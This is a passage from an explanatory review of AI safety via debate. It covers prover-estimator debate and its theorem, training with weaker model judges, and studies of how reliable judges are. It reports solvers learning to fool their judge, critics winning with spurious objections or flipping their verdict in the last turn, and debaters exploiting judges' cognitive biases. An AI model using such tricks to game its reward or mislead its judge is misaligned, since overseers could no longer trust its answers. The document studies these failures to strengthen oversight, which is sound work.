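The trick also works without large numbers. To defend a false claim F, the proponent picks a claim A that neither player can settle, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The proponent can defend each the same way with another unsettled claim, and after ten rounds only one of 1,024 claims is false. Exact rules for "if" do not prevent this, since the proponent follows them correctly.

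The opponent can't be allowed to win just by saying that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that is correct. Whether the argument is flawed or correct, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who trusts it and one who doesn't, and almost any step the judge checks will be fine. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct flawed arguments of this kind for all of the physics questions they had been studying. If the judge accepts any argument in which nobody finds a flaw, the proponent gets close to +1 for a false thesis, but if the judge rejects all such arguments, true theses that need long arguments lose.

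One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), is to give up recursion and have a debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The paper proves that the honest debater can then win with little more computation than solving the problem takes, even if the other debater has unlimited computing power. The number of steps that people have to judge stays fixed, however long the argument is. But a debater has to write the whole argument, which recursive debate was supposed to avoid.

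### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion, but the opponent, now called the estimator, only has to give sensible probabilities instead of finding the flaw. The proponent, now called the prover, decides where the debate goes next.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is "yes".
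2. The prover claims that this probability is too low, about right or too high. It also breaks the question into q subclaims, with a rule for how their answers determine the answer to the question.
3. The estimator states a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. It can therefore express that exactly one of them is false without knowing which.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
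5. In the last round, a person's judgement settles the remaining claim.

The rounds count down from d to 0. In round k, the prover receives

(1/ρ)^k × s × (outcome − p)

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim under discussion, and s is +1 if the prover called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The outcome is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". In the last round it comes from the person. In earlier rounds, the protocol draws answers to the subclaims at random from the estimator's new probabilities and applies the prover's rule. The number ρ is usually greater than 1, so later rounds count for more. Before the first round, the prover also receives (1/ρ)^(d+1) if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability.

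These rewards penalize an inconsistent estimator. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 0.9, then gives 0.6 to each of two independent subclaims that must both be true. The subclaims imply a probability of 0.36 for the claim, so a prover who said 0.9 was too high gains 0.54 on average, before the weighting.

Suppose the prover makes an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false. The estimator gives the thesis a probability of 0 and each subclaim 0.9, which is consistent with exactly one being false. The prover picks a subclaim for the last round and says that 0.9 is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9, so its average gain is zero. The prover also misses the reward it would have received before the first round for a truthful answer. In ordinary recursive debate, the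 same prover would have won nine times in ten.

#### The theorem

The main theorem has two halves. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the breakdown is stable in a sense explained below, an honest prover can expect at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. And for every strategy of the prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average payoff to at most

(share of questions answered correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

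where η can be as small as one likes, at the price of more computation for the estimator. A prover that commits to a strategy first, knowing that the estimator will then find its best reply, therefore does best by answering nearly all questions correctly.

The estimator's computation grows with the prover's, but it also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. That factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs access to the correct answers, so nobody can run it. The proof doesn't show whether ordinary training would find such an estimator, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work.

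#### The stability assumption

A breakdown is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two-thirds of the studies find it effective, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority. An error rate of 1/4 could therefore make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ = 4 regardless of the number of studies. But if a conclusion needs ten subclaims to be true and each has an error rate of 0.01, the conclusion can be wrong with a probability of up to 0.1. That gives ρ = 10, and ρ grows with the number of subclaims.

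(The first version of the paper, from 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. The 2026 version corrects this.)

Large values of ρ make training slow because the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is only 1/ρ^(d+1). For d = 3, this is 1/256 when ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ = 10. Long proofs, in which every step is essential, are therefore a poor fit, while conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence are better suited. If the assumption fails, an honest prover may get no credit for a true answer, but the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff still holds. This is the safer way to fail, although a model might then learn to avoid true claims whose only known arguments are delicate.

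### Training against a weaker judge

In the largest training experiment so far, Kenton and colleagues used a much simpler game, with a single model playing both solver and critic. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on whether each final answer was correct. Its votes determined how the two players split the reward. In this game, the researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results. For comparison, they trained one model without a critic and another with the correct answers as its reward.

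| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program compares the answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, a modest gain of two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after accuracy peaked more important. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. This matters on questions without known answers, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training.

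The result depended on limiting the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. The solver learned to fool an even weaker judge sooner, but adding a reply by the solver offset this.

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, who trained a Qwen3-30B-A3B model in a similar game with easier problems. A weaker model again decided the winner without seeing the correct answers. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In the version with a second critique, the critic would first call a solution correct and then call it wrong in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

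Accuracy may have risen while the judge got worse because the update formula compares each result with the expected one. If the critic persuades the judge to reject 80% of right solutions and 95% of wrong ones, right solutions still do better, so training continues to favour them. But the same rewards also train the critic to be dishonest, and one model both writes the solutions and criticises them.

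#### Does the critic need training?

The research group Arcadia Alignment used selection to imitate training. For each of 28 questions covering programming, formal proofs in Lean and visual puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each exchange and estimated the probability that the solution was right. The researchers then computed what would happen if the solver always submitted the highest-rated of n solutions and the critic always submitted the most damaging of m critiques. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy.

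Without a critic, selecting harder for the judge's approval lowered accuracy on programming but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the problem on programming and Lean, but choosing the most damaging critique instead of a random one made almost no difference to accuracy. Letting the solver reply helped on programming and the puzzles but hurt on Lean.

This result matters for self-play because it suggests that most of the benefit may come from having a critic at all, and little from a critic that learns to win. Kenton and colleagues' main comparison does not settle this, because it compares debate with having no critic. Arcadia Alignment note that their sample was too small to detect slight improvements. Selection for one question at a time also cannot reveal a habit that would fool the judge on many questions. A critic acquires such habits in training,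 and an opponent that keeps learning might stop them.

#### When a critic improves the reward

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how well a weaker judge labels answers as right or wrong. They did not train any models either, but labeling answers is what the judge would do in training. They compared the judge's verdicts with known answers. In their game, the critic first commits to agreeing or disagreeing with the solution and cannot switch. The baseline was a solver that defends its own answer without a critic.

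| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Visual puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

(The score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and the changes are in percentage points. The last two are too small to distinguish from chance.)

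In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a trainer could test for both conditions before starting a training run.

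The gains came mainly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, with the rate of such mistakes falling by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Exchanges after the first critique added no measurable gain, but Elasky and colleagues did not test whether they would help during training.

### How reliable are the judges?

Most questions that call for debate have no answer key, so the reward is only as good as the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* measured this with 507 judgements by non-experts. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft, and another copy argued for a false one. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

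| Judge | Right before | Right after | What the judge read |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | A debate |
| People | 51.3% | 48.8% | One expert arguing for one answer |
| People, weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | A debate |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | A debate |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | A debate |

Human judges were wrong more often than right before the debate, so their improvement is encouraging. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, the truthful debater's average reward would be −0.17 based on the judges' opinions before the debate and +0.15 based on their opinions after it. A weighted vote would raise the second figure to +0.31. Results for model judges were mixed across the many settings tested, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. No way of combining several model judges significantly improved their accuracy.

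An average reward of 0.15 is weak but would be enough if the judges' errors were random, which they are not. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a bias by anchoring the reader on early information, slipping in fallacies, using jargon, or being wordy. On average, the rewriting moved judgements 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent person.

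As a rough illustration combining two different experiments, if a liar could gain 8.6 percentage points in the debates about science, the truthful side would win 49% of the time instead of 57.6%, and its average reward would fall to −0.02. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six model judges, so an arbitrary attempt at manipulation would probably do less, but their debaters did not learn from thousands of verdicts which tricks work best.

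In self-play, the truthful debater can learn the same tricks, which may restore some of the balance. But both copies would then spend their effort on jargon and length, and the judge would still have to work out what is true. A length limit removes one trick because a program can enforce it by counting words, but no program can count fallacies in the same way.

### What the trained games keep from the formal ones

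The experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Wells and colleagues keep the formula game's opposed roles, fixed turn order and zero-sum reward, but drop most of what makes the game work.

| Device | Formula game | Trained games |
|---|---|---|
| Single path | Players narrow the dispute to one last claim | Judge reads the whole solution and the whole critique |
| Commitments | No player can change an earlier value | Solver's final answer is fixed, but the critic may change its view |
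| Exact check at the end | A program checks the last claim | A model gives its opinion, and programs check only format and length |

The loss of the single path may be the most serious. The theorem depends on narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle it reliably, but these judges have to decide whether a whole solution is right. This is manageable for competition mathematics, since Kenton and colleagues' judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. On questions far beyond the judge's ability, these games have no way to narrow the dispute to something the judge can settle.

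Commitments would be the easiest to restore. In Elasky and colleagues' game, the critic has to declare at the start whether it agrees, so it cannot praise a solution and then condemn it in the last turn. A trainer could also easily save a copy of each debater for cross-examination.

Part of a debate can still be checked exactly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. Lean would check the long chains of reasoning in which one hidden error invalidates the conclusion, and the judge would assess claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. The translation of subclaims into Lean would still be open to dispute.
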